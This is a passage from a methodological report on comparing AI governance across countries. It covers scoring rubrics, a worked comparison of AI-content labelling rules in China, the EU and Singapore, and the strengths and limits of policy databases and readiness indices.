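| 3 | Partial: a concrete provision has gaps in scope, authority or detail | A law requires labels on election videos only |
| 4 | Clear: provisions cover the main points and explain how they work | A law specifies who must label which content |
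| 5 | Fully specified: provisions also set out procedure, responsibility, review and, where relevant, enforcement | The law also fixes the format, names a regulator and sets penalties |

An evaluator chooses the highest anchor whose whole description fits, so one excellent clause isn't enough for a 5. The anchors are ranked, but Prabhakar and colleagues don't claim that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They still average the scores, which treats the steps as equal. That is a good reason to read the individual scores before the overall score.

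### When a search fails

A score of 1 means the evaluators searched the right documents and found nothing. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because a ministry hasn't published its guidance, they enter "not scorable". They leave the item out of the average and report the share of items they could score.

The summary of China's labelling rules in Prabhakar and colleagues' appendix, for example, lists the duties but no penalties. An evaluator who relied on it and entered "no penalties" would be wrong, because the rules refer regulators to the penalties in other laws and regulations.

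The choice can change a result considerably. Suppose a criterion has four items, of which three score 4, 4 and 3 and the fourth is unknown:

- Scoring the unknown item as 1 gives (4 + 4 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 3.00.
- Leaving it out gives (4 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 3.67.

Leaving out a missing item is fairer to a country whose documents are hard to find, but it assumes the item would match the average of the others. A government could therefore gain by hiding a weak policy. Evaluators can limit this problem by also reporting the range of possible scores. Here the missing item must score between 1 and 5, so the criterion's score must be between 3.00 and 4.00.

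### A worked comparison: labels on AI-generated content

The table compares labelling rules in China, the EU and Singapore, with a cut-off date of 5 December 2026.

| | China | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | AI Act, Article 50 | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI |
| Legal status | Binding | Binding | Voluntary guidance |
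| Date | In force since 1 September 2025 | Applies since 2 August 2026; marking by older systems since 2 December 2026 | Published in May 2024 |
| Who has duties | AI providers, platforms, app distributors and users | AI providers, and organisations that publish deepfakes or certain texts | Nobody |
| Detail | Visible labels, hidden identifiers in the file, and a mandatory standard for the format | Machine-readable marks and visible disclosure, with no fixed technique | Discusses watermarks and records of origin, with no set format |
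| Sanction | None of its own; penalties in other laws apply | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | None |

The EU's July 2026 regulation left the substance of these duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The figures for the maximum fines come from a client alert by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), which adds that the duties also apply to American companies whose AI output reaches users in the EU.

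Prabhakar and colleagues give the AI Act 5 for legal force. They give 2 to Singapore's general AI framework, and its generative AI framework would get the same score because it is also voluntary. China's measures would probably get 4, the score for binding rules below the level of a statute. For detail, the anchors suggest 5 for China, 4 for the EU and 2 for Singapore. The averages are:

| | Legal force | Detail | Average |
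|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| European Union | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Singapore | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

China and the EU tie, but their rules would affect people very differently:

- A company that sells an image generator has duties in both places. If its worldwide turnover is €10 billion, 3% comes to €300 million, so a breach in the EU could be extremely expensive.
- A newspaper in the EU can publish an AI-written article without a label if a person has substantively reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.
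- A private person who posts an AI-generated video has duties in China. The AI Act's duties for those who use AI systems don't cover personal, non-professional use.
- A video platform has duties under China's labelling measures. Article 50 gives it none for merely distributing other people's videos, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, so a lawyer for the platform would need the whole portfolio.

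Singapore's low average is also easy to misread. In 2024 its parliament banned deepfakes of candidates in online election advertising, so Singapore doesn't leave all deepfakes to voluntary guidance. The table excludes this ban because it isn't a labelling duty.

The tie also depends on which documents count and on the cut-off date. The EU has a code of practice that describes marking techniques in more detail than Article 50 does. Signing it is voluntary, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, but once the Commission and the European AI Board have approved the code, signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. If the evaluators count the code, the EU might get 5 for detail and move ahead of China. If the cut-off date were 30 September 2025, China would be the only one of the three with labelling duties that already applied.

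The first table is therefore better than the scores for most purposes. It could also include other features that *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes, such as whether rules target a technology or its applications, and whether the state intervenes before or after the event.

### Limits of the framework

Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet published a complete set of scores for any country or tested whether several evaluators would agree on them. They recommend measuring agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which treats a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. Until somebody measures this agreement, small differences between countries' scores mean very little.

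Evaluators may well disagree about legal force, because the anchors combine a rule's legal rank with its breadth and its penalties. A 5 requires a broad statute with strong, clearly defined penalties. Prabhakar and colleagues give South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5, although its fines are small. Japan's statute has no penalties, so it doesn't fit the description of a 5, or even of a 4, which requires legal consequences for breaches. Recording rank, breadth and penalties separately would avoid this problem.

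Equal weights are also a choice, with some odd results. Each category carries 20% of the total, each criterion an equal share of its category, and each sub-criterion an equal share of its criterion. Legal force is one of four items under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category:

20% × 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.83%

The item that scores voluntary guidance as 2 and a comprehensive statute as 5 carries about 0.83% of the total, so a country that replaced one with the other and changed nothing else would gain only 0.025 points on the five-point scale. Having an implementation plan carries 3.33%, four times as much, because it is the only item under its criterion. Prabhakar and colleagues present equal weights as a transparent baseline and allow other weights if evaluators declare them before scoring and also report the result under equal weights.

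Close reading takes a lot of work. The framework has more than 60 sub-criteria, so two evaluators covering the eight jurisdictions would have to make over 1,000 judgements, each with a citation. The method therefore suits a comparison of a few countries rather than the 135 that GIRAI's coding covers. Close reading also favours what governments write down. A regulator that works well through informal contacts may score lower than one that publishes excellent procedures but has no staff to follow them.

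### Databases of laws and provisions

Databases cover more material with less effort from the user. AGORA, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, is an open collection of AI laws and policies that anyone can download with full texts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) has a version number and a date, so another researcher can check a result against the same copy.

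AGORA is less suitable for comparing countries because its coverage leans towards recent American law and policy, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The *Documentation* also says that some summaries are unreviewed machine drafts and that annotators may apply the categories inconsistently. Users also need to check each law's current status, because entries can be out of date, like the one for China's draft Measures.

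These gaps carry over into anything built on the data. MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents by risk, sector and other features. This makes it easy to find texts on a given risk. But most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. MIT cautions that the patterns reflect this collection. A topic that is rare on the map could be common in Brazilian law.

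Digital Policy Alert is better for tracking changes in many countries. It covers more than 50 jurisdictions and follows each measure from draft to repeal, using official sources and a two-step review. It has recorded more than 16,000 entries since 2021, but these cover all digital policy, including taxes and data protection, so the total is a poor measure of AI policy.

Its team has also compared some AI rules requirement by requirement. *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) provides a common set of tags for the duties in each text and for those who must fulfil them. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) uses the OECD's AI principles to compare how governments turn shared aims into different requirements. A researcher can use the tags to find the labelling duties in several laws within minutes, but still has to read the provisions to learn how strict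 those duties are.

Counts from databases are risky evidence of a trend. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), from a Brazilian think tank, describes 734 AI policy instruments and a dramatic expansion from 2021 onward. The institute's own annual figures give a different impression:

| Year | New instruments |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 118 |
| 2019 | 130 |
| 2020 | 79 |
| 2021 | 60 |
| 2022 | 101 |
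| 2023 | 98 |
| 2024 | 77 |

The peak was in 2019, but the cumulative total kept growing because new entries were added and none were removed. The fall in 2024 may not be real, because the institute suspects that its source databases were out of date.

The share of binding rules also depends on what a database includes. Laws and binding agreements make up 24 of Igarapé's 734 instruments, or about 3%, while about 24% of the recent frameworks in GIRAI are binding. Much of the gap is probably because Igarapé also counts initiatives by companies and non-profits, such as corporate AI principles. Igarapé classes China's Interim Measures as one of only three comprehensive AI laws in the world, although they cover just one kind of system.

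### Country assessments and modular indices

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology examines one country at a time, in more depth. Each national assessment brings together officials and other stakeholders, reviews documents, and examines legal, social, economic, scientific, educational and technical conditions to produce recommendations for that country. This is likely to uncover problems that a foreign researcher would not find by reading statutes, such as two ministries each expecting the other to act.

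Levy Yeyati notes that the more an assessment reflects local conditions, the harder it is to keep consistent across countries. Such an assessment also takes far more time than a database search, and officials who take part may be reluctant to criticise their own ministry. A UNESCO assessment is a good basis for a reform plan, but not for deciding which of two countries has stronger rules.

Levy Yeyati proposes using two instruments together. The first is a composite index built from the parts of existing indices. Its builders would sort the parts into six groups, drop duplicates, rescale the rest and average them with equal weights. The index would be cheap to build and cover many countries, but it would keep any errors in the original data.

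The second, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, does not rank countries. Every country would measure the same foundations, such as electricity, digital skills and institutions. Each would then choose modules that match its priorities, such as innovation or social protection, and set the weights after consulting businesses and citizens. Levy Yeyati wants to keep the results separate from development finance so that governments have less reason to pursue higher scores.

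Choosing its own modules would suit a government that wants to track progress towards its own goals, but countries with different modules would be hard to compare. A government could also choose the modules on which it expects to do well. The proposal has no obvious check on this, because regional development institutions would give technical support but not score anyone. Some of the suggested indicators would also be expensive to collect, such as the share of failed AI start-ups whose founders tried again.

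The composite index would also create the incentives that Levy Yeyati criticises. He lists attracting investment among its uses, so governments would still have a reason to seek a higher score.

### Matching the evidence to the use

| Intended use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding laws | A search of at least two databases, then the current official text of each law, with its status and dates |
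| Describing a trend | The same countries, sources and counting rules for every year; new instruments per year as well as totals; a check for late entries |
| Comparing two countries | Frozen portfolios, a cited provision for every entry, independent evaluators, and local lawyers to check the reading |
| Allocating money | All the evidence for a two-country comparison, plus evidence of what officials and companies do, rank intervals for any index involved, and a rule for countries close to the threshold |
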